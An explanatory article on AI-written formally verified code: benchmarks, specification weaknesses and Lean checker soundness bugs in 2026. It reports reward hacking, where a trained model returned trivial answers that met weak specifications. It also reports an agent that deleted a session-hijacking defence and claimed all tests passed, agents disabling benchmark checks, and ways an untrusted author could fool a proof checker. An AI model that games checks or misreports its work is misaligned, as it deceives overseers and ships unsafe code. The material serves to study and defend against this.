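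To pass the end-to-end test, a model must get the specification, program and proof right on the same problem. Its precondition must be equivalent to the experts' version, and its postcondition must accept the correct outputs and reject the incorrect ones. The program must pass its tests, and Verus must accept the proof. A valid proof of the wrong specification counts as a failure. If the three parts succeeded independently at the rates above, the model would pass on 7.7% of problems, close to the measured 6.76%. The model failed most often on the proof, but even with perfect proofs, specification errors would have limited it to about 57%.

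The low score seems to contradict the high ones on DafnyBench until one compares what the models had to do:

| Test | Model receives | Model writes | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, with AxDafny | specification and code | proof annotations | up to 20 | 92.7% |
| Vericoding in Dafny, best model | specification | code and proof | 5, or 10 for large-number arithmetic | 67.5% |
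| Competition problems, with AxDafny | description and specification | code and proof | up to 20 | 56.4% |
| VeriContest, end to end | description | specification, code and proof | 1 | 6.76% |

The language also differs, since only VeriContest uses Verus here. VeriContest's proofs are also long, with a median of 94 lines for 33 lines of code and a maximum of 1,769. One reason is that a greedy program, which always takes the locally best option, can be very short but may need several lemmas to prove that its result is the best overall. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for nearly all problems at every level of difficulty, but its proof success rate fell from 30.4% on the easiest Codeforces problems to 3.7% on the hardest.

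A formal specification can make programming harder for a model. In a study by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote code that passed the tests for 97.51% of the problems when given only the description, 84.49% when given both the description and the specification, and 77.44% when given only the specification. Models often copied number types that exist only in Verus specifications into the executable code, which then failed to compile. Bursuc and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding descriptions to specifications, but they used different tasks and counted verified programs rather than programs that passed tests.

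Some results for problems stated in plain language look much better. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 4-31B, a model anyone can download, produced programs that Dafny accepted for 10 of 11 problems (90.91%) after receiving the verifier's errors. Dafny's acceptance does not by itself show that the model's specification was right. On VeriContest's LeetCode part, Vempaty and colleagues used seven cooperating agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and reached a success rate of 7.79%, against 1.88% for a single attempt by the same model. They acknowledge that the two procedures had different repair budgets.

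Proof has since become much easier. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues at the verification company Asymptotic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the specifications and code of 1,007 VeriContest problems. Their tool translates both into Lean, turning the specifications into 1,325 theorems. Automatic methods try each theorem first. An agent then has up to three hours and 40 official checks, and it can run Lean without limit between checks. The agents proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof.

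The change of language and unlimited feedback could explain much of that jump, so Serbanuta and colleagues also ran the original Verus task. They chose the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowed ten attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 49, including 18 on the first attempt. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have been trained on some of them. This is less of a concern for the Lean results because nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems, though a model could have learned a useful invariant from the Verus version.

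The results also depend on the model. In a smaller test on ten of the Lean theorems, with the same tools and instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it attempted. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest, where it proved eight. Serbanuta and colleagues consider these figures only indicative, because the sample is small and contains few hard theorems.

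These proof experiments remove the largest obstacle that Xie and colleagues found in May, but none of them required the model to write the specification. The end-to-end task still depends on that step, and GPT-5.5 failed at it more than four times in ten. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' software, for which people or agents have to write specifications from scratch.

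### Proofs that must fit together

Nearly all of these tasks involve a single function, perhaps with a few helpers. In larger programs, functions call one another, and a verifier such as Dafny checks each function separately. When one function calls another, the verifier uses only the called function's contract, not its code.

Suppose the bank adds a function that pays salaries by calling transfer once for each employee. Its postcondition says that every employee's balance rises by the right amount. If the contract of transfer guarantees only that balances stay non-negative and that their total stays the same, the verifier cannot derive this postcondition and rejects the salary function, even though both functions may be correct and transfer may already have a valid proof. The verifier reports the error in the salary function, but the model has to fix it by adding to the contract of transfer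 how much each account gains or loses. The model then has to prove the stronger contract.

A loop that works on one function with a fixed contract cannot make such a repair. The benchmark DafnyComp tests how well models handle specifications and proofs that span several parts of a program. According to *Re:Form* (2025), its designers combined simple functions from existing Python datasets into larger programs. A language model then translated each program into Dafny and used the verifier's errors to repair it, until the file had specifications and a valid proof. This method produces many examples with little manual work, but their functions may be connected in simpler or odder ways than in code that engineers write.

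The vericoding benchmark also includes tasks with several functions. In one, the model must write the insert and remove operations of a heap, a data structure that always removes its smallest or largest element first, and prove that removing every element yields a sorted list. Even if each operation looks right, the two may not support that proof. This task belongs to a group of 4,006 Lean tasks, of which GPT-5 solved 38.0%. Bursuc and colleagues report the group separately because its weaker specifications allow more trivial solutions.

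A model can also divide up a single proof in the same way, by splitting it into lemmas and proving each one separately. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a system that does this in Lean and revises the pieces that fail. On a small pilot set, the system raised the underlying model's success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. It also solved 7 of 42 tasks from another benchmark that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Its first results on tasks from a complete cryptographic library were weak.

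### Training on the verifier's verdict

All the methods so far leave the model unchanged. A developer can also train the model on verification, but examples are scarce. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files and 400 million Python files on GitHub. A verifier helps make up for this shortage because it can check new attempts without a human expert.

The simplest training method is to collect successful attempts and train another model to imitate them. Banerjee and colleagues trained two small Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on data from larger models' verification attempts. The models reached 68% and 70% on DafnyBench, about the level of the best large model in 2024. *Re:Form* reports large gains from training on examples, enough for its model to beat much larger commercial models on the same benchmark.

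Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own attempts, including the failures. Tan used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes several solutions to the same task, and the compiler and verifier score each one. In the simplest version, an accepted solution earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The training program then compares each reward r with the others in the group:

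advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the verifier accepts two solutions out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Training then makes the accepted solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The tasks therefore have to be easy enough for the model to solve sometimes, which is one reason to train it on finished examples first.

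In Tan's first experiment, on Dafny tasks adapted from programming exercises, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Part of that gain came from the model learning to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. If the ledger's invariant were the only specification, an empty transfer function would earn the full reward, and training would make such answers more common.

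Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and changed the training to let the model see the verifier's errors and revise its answer over several turns. The new training rewarded successful repairs as well as good first drafts. On the cleaned tasks, the share of verified solutions rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain is smaller than the one in the first experiment but better evidence that the model learned to write verified programs.

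## Whether the specification says what was meant

Tan removed training tasks whose specifications were so weak or so revealing that a model could meet them without solving the problem. No proof can settle how well a specification captures what people wanted (its specification fidelity), because intentions aren't formal objects. Someone could prove that the specification agrees with a second, more careful formal statement of the intent, but that statement might be wrong too. Eventually a person has to read a formal text and judge whether it matches what they had in mind.

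Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, use two sets of programs to describe the problem. U is the set of programs the user would be happy with, and S is the set of programs that satisfy the specification. A verifier can show that a program belongs to S, but no procedure can test whether it belongs to U, because only the user knows what U contains. For example, a request for "a file at /some/path" leaves out the file's contents, its owner and who may read it. Some of these details are in the user's mind and others depend on the machine.

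A specification can fail to match the intent by being too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, some programs satisfy it without doing what was meant, so a wrong program can pass. If it is too strong, the verifier rejects some good programs. People tend to notice when a specification is too strong, because a proof they expected to succeed fails. A weak specification makes the proof easier, so it produces no error message. In the extreme case the proof is vacuous, meaning that it is valid but establishes nothing useful about the program.

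### The maximum of a list

Vempaty and colleagues argue that "verified" can refer to three different achievements: the verifier accepted the file, the proof concerns a stated specification, or that specification captures the requirement. They illustrate the difference with a function that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, their first case looks roughly like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
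{
  result in nums &&
  forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= result
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The predicate (a named condition) correctly defines the maximum as an element of the list that no other element exceeds. But the method has no postcondition, so nothing requires its result to satisfy the predicate. Dafny accepts the method even though it returns 0 for every list, because Dafny checks only that the method ends and performs no illegal operation.

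In the second case the method does have a postcondition that names the predicate, but the predicate is too weak:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], the method returns 0 instead of the maximum, 7, but Dafny still verifies it because the postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. The postcondition also rules out −2, the correct maximum of [−4, −2], so a correct method would fail verification unless the precondition excluded lists containing only negative numbers.

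Vempaty and colleagues wrote an automatic check for the first fault. It requires at least one postcondition that names a predicate or function from the accompanying specification. The check inspects only the file's structure and takes less than 10 milliseconds. It rejects the first version of Max but accepts the second. It also rejects some good code, because an author can write a meaningful postcondition such as "r == 2 * x" directly into the method without naming any predicate.

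### Programs accepted without a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues studied how often Dafny accepts a program whose specification does not say what was meant. They reproduced a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and the system converts it to Python if Dafny accepts it. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each problem in three collections of Python exercises.

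| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition names part of the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| All programs that passed the exercise's tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

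The contrast between 99.1% and 1.9% is easy to misread. Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference to the specification does not show that a proof is empty, since the postcondition may be in the method itself. The row above avoids this problem. Of the accepted HumanEval programs, 94.7% had no postcondition at all, so Dafny had proved nothing general about their results.

The prompt probably explains much of this. Its worked example, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original pipeline, has a method without postconditions and a main program that lists expected outputs. Dafny assumes those outputs are right during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model's programs had the same form. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of quality, not the pipeline. They didn't test other prompts or models, so their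 figures describe only this prompt and model.

The test results show that the acceptance rate is a poor measure of correctness here. Most of the HumanEval programs were correct, but their proofs did not establish that. On LiveCodeBench, Dafny accepted 92% of the programs but only 55% passed the tests. Programs with a postcondition passed less often than those without, by 6.5 to 14 percentage points depending on the collection. The model may have written more postconditions for harder problems, so this difference doesn't show that postconditions harm the code.

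The same researchers had met the problem in their own seven-agent pipeline. In an early audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the check for a named predicate. They built the check into the pipeline, so that every component it now delivers as verified passes. They then ran the finished Rust programs on tests the agents had not seen:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode part |
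|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Every component verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified but failed the hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

A weak specification may explain these failures, but so may an error introduced by Dafny's conversion to Rust, faulty code for passing data in and out, an exceeded resource limit, or an incorrect expected output. Vempaty and colleagues do not say how often each of these happened. In the AxDafny experiment, time or memory limits caused all such failures.

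Better evidence comes from the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had a valid proof and passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues compared each program's specification with what the benchmark's experts had intended, and only 535 (40.7%) passed this comparison. The rest differed from the experts' version, although neither the proof nor the tests had revealed a fault. Not every difference is dangerous. For example, a program proved correct for more inputs than necessary also fails, because its precondition differs from the experts' version.

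### How often specifications are wrong

Published benchmarks contain weak specifications too. Bursuc and colleagues manually inspected roughly 120 successful solutions from the vericoding benchmark, five chosen at random for each language and data source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Many of the weak specifications were in Verus, where translation had lost part of the original meaning, while some in Lean had been weak from the start. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions that met it.

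These percentages are rough because the sample is small and gives a source with 58 tasks the same weight as one with 600. It also covers only solved tasks, and weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they may be rarer in the benchmark as a whole. Bursuc and colleagues point out that a task with a weak specification is still a valid exercise in vericoding, though not the one its designers intended. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it is a problem for a customer if the proof is about a different program from the one they ordered.

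The VeriContest specifications received much more attention. An AI coding agent drafted most of them, and Xie and colleagues had at least two experts review each one. In all, they found that 132 of the 1,006 specifications (13.1%) needed correction. In one puzzle about tomato and cheese slices, the answer is a pair of numbers, or an empty list if no pair works. The draft allowed a program to return a pair only if a solution existed, but did not require it to return a pair whenever a solution existed. A program that always returned the empty list would have satisfied that clause, much as an empty transfer function satisfies the ledger's invariant. The reviewers disagreed about this case at first, then replaced "only if" with "if and only if".

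When models write specifications from a description, the failure rate alone is a poor measure of the danger. GPT-5.5 failed on 43% of the VeriContest problems, but 72% of those failures were syntax errors, which the verifier reports at once. In the remaining failures, about 12% of all problems, the specification looked valid but differed from the experts' version, usually in the precondition. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote such specifications for about 37% of the problems and matching ones for only 27%, so its specifications that were free of syntax errors were wrong more often than right.

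One of Claude's answers shows how such an error stays hidden. The task was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or to return −1 twice if the number does not occur. Claude wrote a correct binary search program that passed every test, and Verus accepted the accompanying proof. But the postcondition required only that the result contain two numbers, so Verus would also have accepted a function that always returned [0, 0]. If somebody later broke the search while making it faster, checking this postcondition would not reveal the mistake. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for the same problem but failed to prove it. A team that ranked the two answers by whether Verus accepted them would have preferred Claude's, even though its specification guaranteed almost nothing.

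### When training rewards weak specifications

In his first experiment, Tan trained a small Qwen model on 618 Dafny tasks and tested it on another 265. A verified program earned 1 point, and a program that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1. The figure that rose to 58.1% was therefore the average reward, not the share of tasks solved.

The scoring script rejected any program that changed the preconditions or postconditions, or that told Dafny to skip the verification. The model found high-scoring answers without doing either. In a task about packing cowbells into boxes, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and this body earned the full reward:

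```
  result := 0;
```

Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification contained a helper function that computed this area, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value. The model wrote a program that just called the helper. Unlike the cowbell program, which is wrong and would harm a user, the farm program returns the right number. It harms only the training, because the model learns to copy an answer instead of working one out.

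Tan noticed the pattern in the model's answers to five test prompts, which he logged throughout training. The answers soon became very short and hardly changed between checkpoints. Five prompts are enough to show that the model exploited weak specifications, but too few to measure how much of the gain came from doing so.

To clean the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 tasks met his thresholds, including 196 of the 677 derived from programming exercises, the group he had used before. These numbers don't measure how many specifications were weak, because the filter also removed tasks that were too easy. In a new run on the remaining tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Some weak specifications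 may have passed the filter, since it relied on a language model's ratings.

### Running the postcondition

A more objective test is to run the postcondition as a program. Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe that translates a Verus postcondition into executable Rust code. The code takes an input and a proposed output and checks whether the postcondition allows that pair. The postcondition should allow every correct output and reject every incorrect one.

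Suppose the postcondition of Max requires that no element be larger than the result, but the author forgets to require that the result be in the list. For [5, 3, 7], the postcondition accepts 7, as it should. It also accepts 8, which isn't in the list, so the specification is incomplete.

The method needs many wrong outputs, preferably ones that a real mistake could produce. Xie and colleagues generated them in three ways. A language model wrote five subtly broken versions of each correct program, for example with a loop that stops one step early. A standard tool made small mechanical edits to the programs, such as swapping one operator for another. Finally, a script altered correct outputs directly by adding 1, reversing a list or dropping an element. The typical problem had about 2,600 wrong outputs.

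The tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions that had already passed expert review. One was in the reference specification for the search problem above. It described valid positions but did not require each returned number to be −1 or at least 0, so it accepted [−9, −8].

Post2Exe could translate only 85% of the postconditions. It fails on conditions that range over infinitely many values, such as "for every whole number n", because a program cannot check them all. Harder problems use such conditions more often. The tool failed on 5% of the easy LeetCode problems and 18% of the hard ones, so it is most likely to fail on the specifications that are hardest to read. Experts examined the untranslated postconditions by hand and found another 13 that were incomplete.

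Even when the translation works, the method can find a weakness only if one of the wrong outputs reveals it. It also needs correct outputs to start from, which VeriContest took from programs that the competition sites had already accepted. A team writing new software has no such program, so people have to supply the expected results for at least a few dozen inputs.

### Breaking the code on purpose

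Another test needs no expected outputs. An engineer changes what the code does, leaves the specification alone and runs the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification does not exclude the changed behaviour. In the weak version of Max, the engineer could replace "result := 0" with "result := 5" and Dafny would still accept it, which would show that the postcondition hardly restricts the result. A script can generate hundreds of these changed programs, called mutants, and list the ones the verifier accepts.

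A surviving mutant needs interpretation, because some changes don't matter. For instance, if a list contains its largest number twice, a function can pick either copy and return the same value.

A rejected mutant is even weaker evidence, because the verifier may reject it for a reason unrelated to the postcondition. For example, a correct version of Max for lists of non-negative numbers might have a loop invariant that the result so far is the largest number seen, and a postcondition that requires only a non-negative result. If the engineer reverses the comparison in the loop, the function returns the smallest number. The invariant is now false, so the verifier rejects the mutant, and the specification appears to have caught the error. But the mutant would pass with a weaker invariant, since the smallest number is also non-negative. Ruling this out would require a search for a new proof for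 each mutant. A language model can do that, but the test then needs much more computation, and a failed search still doesn't show that no proof exists.

### Comparing independent versions

Errors also become visible when two statements of the same requirement disagree. Clover, a system proposed in 2023, checks whether a program, its specification and its plain-language description are consistent. One way to check a specification against a program is to have a model write a new program from the specification alone, then compare the two programs' outputs. Given the weak specification of Max, the model might write a function that returns 0, and the mismatch would expose the missing requirement. But the model might instead guess from the function's name that the function should return the maximum, and the two programs would then agree even though the specification is weak.

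Consistency checks miss any error that all versions share. If the description omits what should happen when an account pays itself, the code and the specification may both ignore the case and still be consistent. If one model writes every version, it can also repeat the same misreading of the description in each.

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a system that checks coding tasks for contradictions between the description and the tests before an AI agent starts work. In one example, a task asked an agent to preserve a defence against attackers who take over a user's login session, but a corrupted test required behaviour that conflicted with that defence. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed.

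SpecGuard works in three steps:

1. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them.
3. A third agent connects the two, so that Lean can check whether the specification fails one of the tests. If it does, Lean produces a proof that no program can agree with both.

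Biyani and Dvijotham tried SpecGuard on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, after deliberately corrupting the tests. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected 57% of the conflicts and proved 51%. It was inconclusive on 35% and wrongly reported no conflict on 8%. A majority vote over five direct judgments by the same model missed 40% of the conflicts, but raised fewer false alarms on the uncorrupted tasks, 2.3% compared with SpecGuard's 6%. Of 22 genuine conflicts from recent GitHub projects, SpecGuard found nine, missed one and was inconclusive on twelve.

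Like any formal proof, SpecGuard's Lean proofs cannot show that a formal text matches its plain-language original. They show only that two formal texts contradict each other. When Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 formalizations behind successful proofs, they judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. Among 99 wrong verdicts they examined, none came from Lean's proof checking, and 69% came from the step that connects the specification to the tests. SpecGuard also assumes the description is right and looks only for contradictions. A weak specification usually contradicts nothing, so SpecGuard would not report it.

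SpecGuard also tested its first agent's specifications on simple problems. On 187 tasks with specifications written by people, Lean proved that 180 of the agent's versions (96%) were equivalent to the originals. GPT-5.5 reached 57% on VeriContest, though the tasks, language and scoring were different. One likely reason for the gap is that SpecGuard's agents can correct their syntax errors with the compiler's help, whereas GPT-5.5 had a single attempt. The model may also have seen some of the human-written specifications, which have been public since 2025.

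### What a person can check

All these methods still leave the last judgment to a person. Councilman and colleagues try to make that judgment easier with a formal query language that resembles ordinary English and uses the same concepts as the user's request. The user reads the query and confirms that it reflects the request. Their tool, Astrogator, then checks the model's code against the query. The code is written in Ansible, a language for configuring many computers at once.

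Suppose a user wants the Python package numpy installed for everyone on a set of machines. The user can confirm a query expressing this requirement without knowing Ansible. Checking the code takes more expertise, because on Debian, a version of Linux, the package has a different name and a different program must install it. Councilman and colleagues saw models get both details wrong.

On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These figures measure only the comparison between code and query, not whether users notice when a query is wrong or incomplete. The approach also depends on a narrow field in which a designer can list the relevant actions in advance, and Councilman and colleagues doubt that their verification method would work for all languages.

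In most other settings, people have to read the specification itself. In VeriContest it is only slightly shorter than the program, with a median of 26 lines of specification for 33 lines of code, although supporters of formal verification often argue that reading the specification is practical because it is shorter. The experts spent about seven minutes on each problem, including the code and the proof. Their review led to 45 corrections but missed another 60 faults, which were found by running the postconditions afterwards. They did better with preconditions, which are mostly simple limits on the input. Two reviewers agreed on 99% of those, compared with 86% of the postconditions that Post2Exe could not translate.

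This is an argument for proving a few critical invariants before attempting a full specification. The ledger's invariant takes two lines, and an accountant who has never programmed can understand them. Noticing what those lines leave out is harder, but concrete cases help. A reader who has overlooked a missing clause in a page of logic will probably still see that [−9, −8] cannot be a pair of positions in a list. Reviewers should therefore receive the specification together with the strangest outputs it allows.

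## How the checker is protected against an untrusted author

Once people have settled the specification, a program called the checker accepts or rejects the author's code and proof. Its verdict can be trusted only if the author cannot tamper with the checker, the specification it reads or the machine it runs on. Training makes this protection more pressing, because a model rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded for false proofs that a faulty checker accepts. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) describes public benchmark runs in which AI agents earned full marks by disabling part of the check.

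The developers of Lean distinguish two kinds of author in their manual. An honest author may make mistakes but wants a valid proof, whereas a malicious one exploits bugs or misleads the reader. They count AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. An acceptance check for such proofs has to do five things:

1. Take the specification from a copy the author cannot edit, and confirm that the proof is about that statement.
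2. Reject placeholders. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, so that people can work on one part of a file at a time.
3. List every axiom the theorem rests on, and reject any that the author added. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof.
4. Build the submission in a clean, isolated environment, where its code cannot reach the checker.
5. Recheck the finished proof with a second program that other people wrote.

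The vericoding benchmark's script covers part of this list, but its text scan works only if it looks for every forbidden word. Lean also lets authors define new notation and write programs that generate proofs, which can hide a placeholder from the scan. Examining the finished proof is safer because a placeholder appears there as an axiom, however the source was written.

### What the kernel receives

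In Lean, a program called the elaborator turns the author's text into a proof term, a formal object in which every step is explicit. To do this, it expands the notation, works out details the author left implicit and runs commands such as "simplify". The kernel then checks the proof term.

The elaborator and its commands are large, and anyone can extend them, but the kernel doesn't rely on them. If a bug in a command produces a wrong step, the kernel rejects the term, so the bug wastes some of the author's time but doesn't produce a false theorem. People therefore have to trust only the kernel, which is small enough that they can hope to read all of it.

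Lean can also export its proof terms to a file in a simple format that other programs can read and check. The idea behind this is the de Bruijn criterion, under which a proof assistant stores the whole low-level proof, so a sceptic can write a small checker and trust only that checker and the logic (Paulson, 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*).

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, compares this with Robin Milner's 1970s design for the proof assistant LCF. Milner's computer had little more than 1 MB of memory, too little to store long proofs, so his system kept each theorem and discarded its proof. Theorems belong to a protected data type, and only the kernel, the set of functions that implement the rules of logic, can create them. This also prevents invalid steps, but it leaves no certificate for a second program to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel.

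Neither design stops an author from changing what a statement appears to say. In 2022, Paulson imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with the way formulas are displayed. He thought planning for this was somewhat paranoid. With Lean, the danger is practical, because the author's commands are programs that run while Lean builds the file. They can add theorems that the kernel has not checked, change the meaning of a statement, or attack the computer.

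### Four levels of checking

The Lean manual describes four checks, each of which catches more than the one before:

| Check | What it does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Show that the kernel accepted a proof of the theorem | Catches unfinished proofs and honest bugs in commands |
| Axiom listing | Lists the axioms behind the theorem and everything it depends on | Catches placeholders and added axioms elsewhere in the project |
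| lean4checker | Reads the stored proofs and replays them through the kernel | Catches theorems that a program added without a check |
| comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox and compares its theorem with a trusted copy | Catches altered statements and attacks on the machine |

Suppose a model has to prove that the faulty transfer function preserves the total of all balances. It could put an axiom in another file stating that every transfer preserves the total, and derive the theorem from that. The editor would show its tick marks, because the theorem does follow from the axiom. But the added axiom would appear in the axiom listing. An ordinary Lean proof rests on at most three standard axioms, so any other axiom in the listing needs an explanation.

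The model could also leave the axioms alone and redefine "total" as a function that always returns 0. Every transfer then preserves the total, and the theorem looks the same on the page. *Comparator*, which Lean's developers first built for AI mathematics competitions, guards against this. The receiver writes a "challenge" file that contains the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. The tool then works as follows:

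1. It builds the challenge and the author's solution in sandboxes, which restrict what running code can change, and exports both results.
2. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, is the same in both.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms on the receiver's list.
4. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the receiver wishes, through nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the language Rust.

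The result still depends on the sandbox, the operating system and the proof-checking kernel. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. The receiver must also not have compiled the solution earlier on the same machine, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge file. Alexeev (2025) objected in a forum for Lean users that this requirement doesn't fit his work, because he often spends a long time on parts of a solution before it is finished. A software team can avoid the problem by running the check on a separate machine that has never executed the model's code.

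In vericoding, the model supplies the program as well as the proof. In comparator's terms, the program is a "definition hole", and the tool checks its name and type but not whether its content is what the receiver wanted. In the documentation's example, the challenge is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, is true or false. An author can fill the hole with the hypothesis itself and correctly prove that it is equivalent to itself. The same trick appeared in Tan's experiment, where the farm program called the helper that already computed the answer. A person or another program therefore has to inspect whatever fills the hole.

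Not every service that checks Lean proofs is this strict. Axiom Math's *verify proof* trusts the Lean environment so that it can handle many proofs quickly. Axiom Math warns in the documentation that a creative adversary can make an invalid proof look valid, and refers users with untrusted code to slower tools that isolate each proof. *SafeVerify*, which checks submissions for a website where people write Lean programs with AI, compares a submitted file with its specification and guards against added axioms and manipulation of the environment. A claim that Lean has verified some code is therefore incomplete unless it names the check used.

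With verifiers such as Dafny, the receiver has to trust the SMT solver, and solvers have soundness bugs too. The software company TBTL found one in cvc5, a widely used solver, while testing its own verifier for cryptographic programs. The bug could have invalidated proofs about such programs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* attributes it to a misplaced overflow check.

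### False proofs in 2026

A soundness bug in a kernel is worse than an ordinary bug because it can let an author prove a false statement, such as 0 = 1. Any statement follows from a false one, so the author could then prove that any program meets any specification.

In March 2026, a researcher working with Claude Opus 4.6 and with help from experts found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq. The search found none in Lean's official kernel, but by July others had found some. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel accepted certain definitions that referred to variables with no meaning outside their original context. An author could exploit this only with a program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. According to the Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July, which announced the fix, the bug did not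 affect comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

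On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug, reduced it to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it as issue #14576. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes the account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. When the kernel processed certain data types nested inside others, it dropped some of their arguments without checking them, so it could accept an ill-formed definition. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. De Moura's team proposed a fix within an hour of the report, and the Lean (2026) release notes announced a corrected version the same day.

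Nanoda did check those arguments, but an older version had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and the current version no longer contained. The Collatz proof exploited both bugs, since the part that Lean's kernel never examined was wrongly accepted by the older nanoda.

All four levels in the manual would have missed the Lean bug. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used it to prove that 0 = 1. The axiom listing showed no axioms, and replaying the proof through the kernel succeeded. Comparator was vulnerable too, unless the receiver had added an up-to-date nanoda. When Brossard wrote on 2 August, the bug had no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, so a company that relies on CVE to learn about urgent updates would not have heard of it.

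De Moura's team then examined the kernel more closely. The Lean (2026) release notes of 10 August list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five, including the Collatz bug, also affected users of comparator who ran no external checker. Other changes made the kernel stricter without fixing a known fault.

More bugs followed in the release of 21 August. In one case, the kernel misjudged whether some expressions were logical statements and so skipped a safeguard. The first fix was incomplete because another part of the kernel contained a copy of the old code. OpenAI's internal models generated a false proof using this bug. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI submitted the proof, and the Lean team added it to the kernel's tests.

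Selsam's models also found a fault in how the kernel recorded which expressions it had already found equal. The kernel combined earlier results, so the result of a check could depend on what it had checked before. An OpenAI agent used this fault to construct two different false proofs. The developers replaced the mechanism with a simpler record of individual comparisons.

The Lean (2026) release notes for that version also say how other checkers dealt with these bugs. Together with the July case, they give a small record of how often a second checker helps:

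| Bug in Lean's official kernel | Did nanoda accept the false proof? | Was lean4lean affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments (Collatz) | Yes, in a week-old version with a different bug | Yes |
| Misjudged logical statements | Yes | Probably not |
| Combined comparison results | No, it rejected both | Not reported |
| Memory corruption by an overflowing counter | No | Not reported |

Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, shared the Collatz bug because its code for these data types was ported from the official kernel.

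The September case was of a different kind. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows an absurdly short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years, with tick marks beside it in the editor. The company found the underlying bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean has a logical definition of a function that cuts a piece out of a text, and a faster compiled version. For one extreme input, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original.

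The bug was outside the kernel. Lean lets authors prove a statement by running compiled code, and it records an extra axiom each time they do, so the false proof rested on four axioms instead of three, and the listing showed the fourth. Comparator would have rejected the proof unless the receiver had permitted that axiom. The Lean team fixed the memory error behind the bug about three hours after the report and made the two versions agree within five days.

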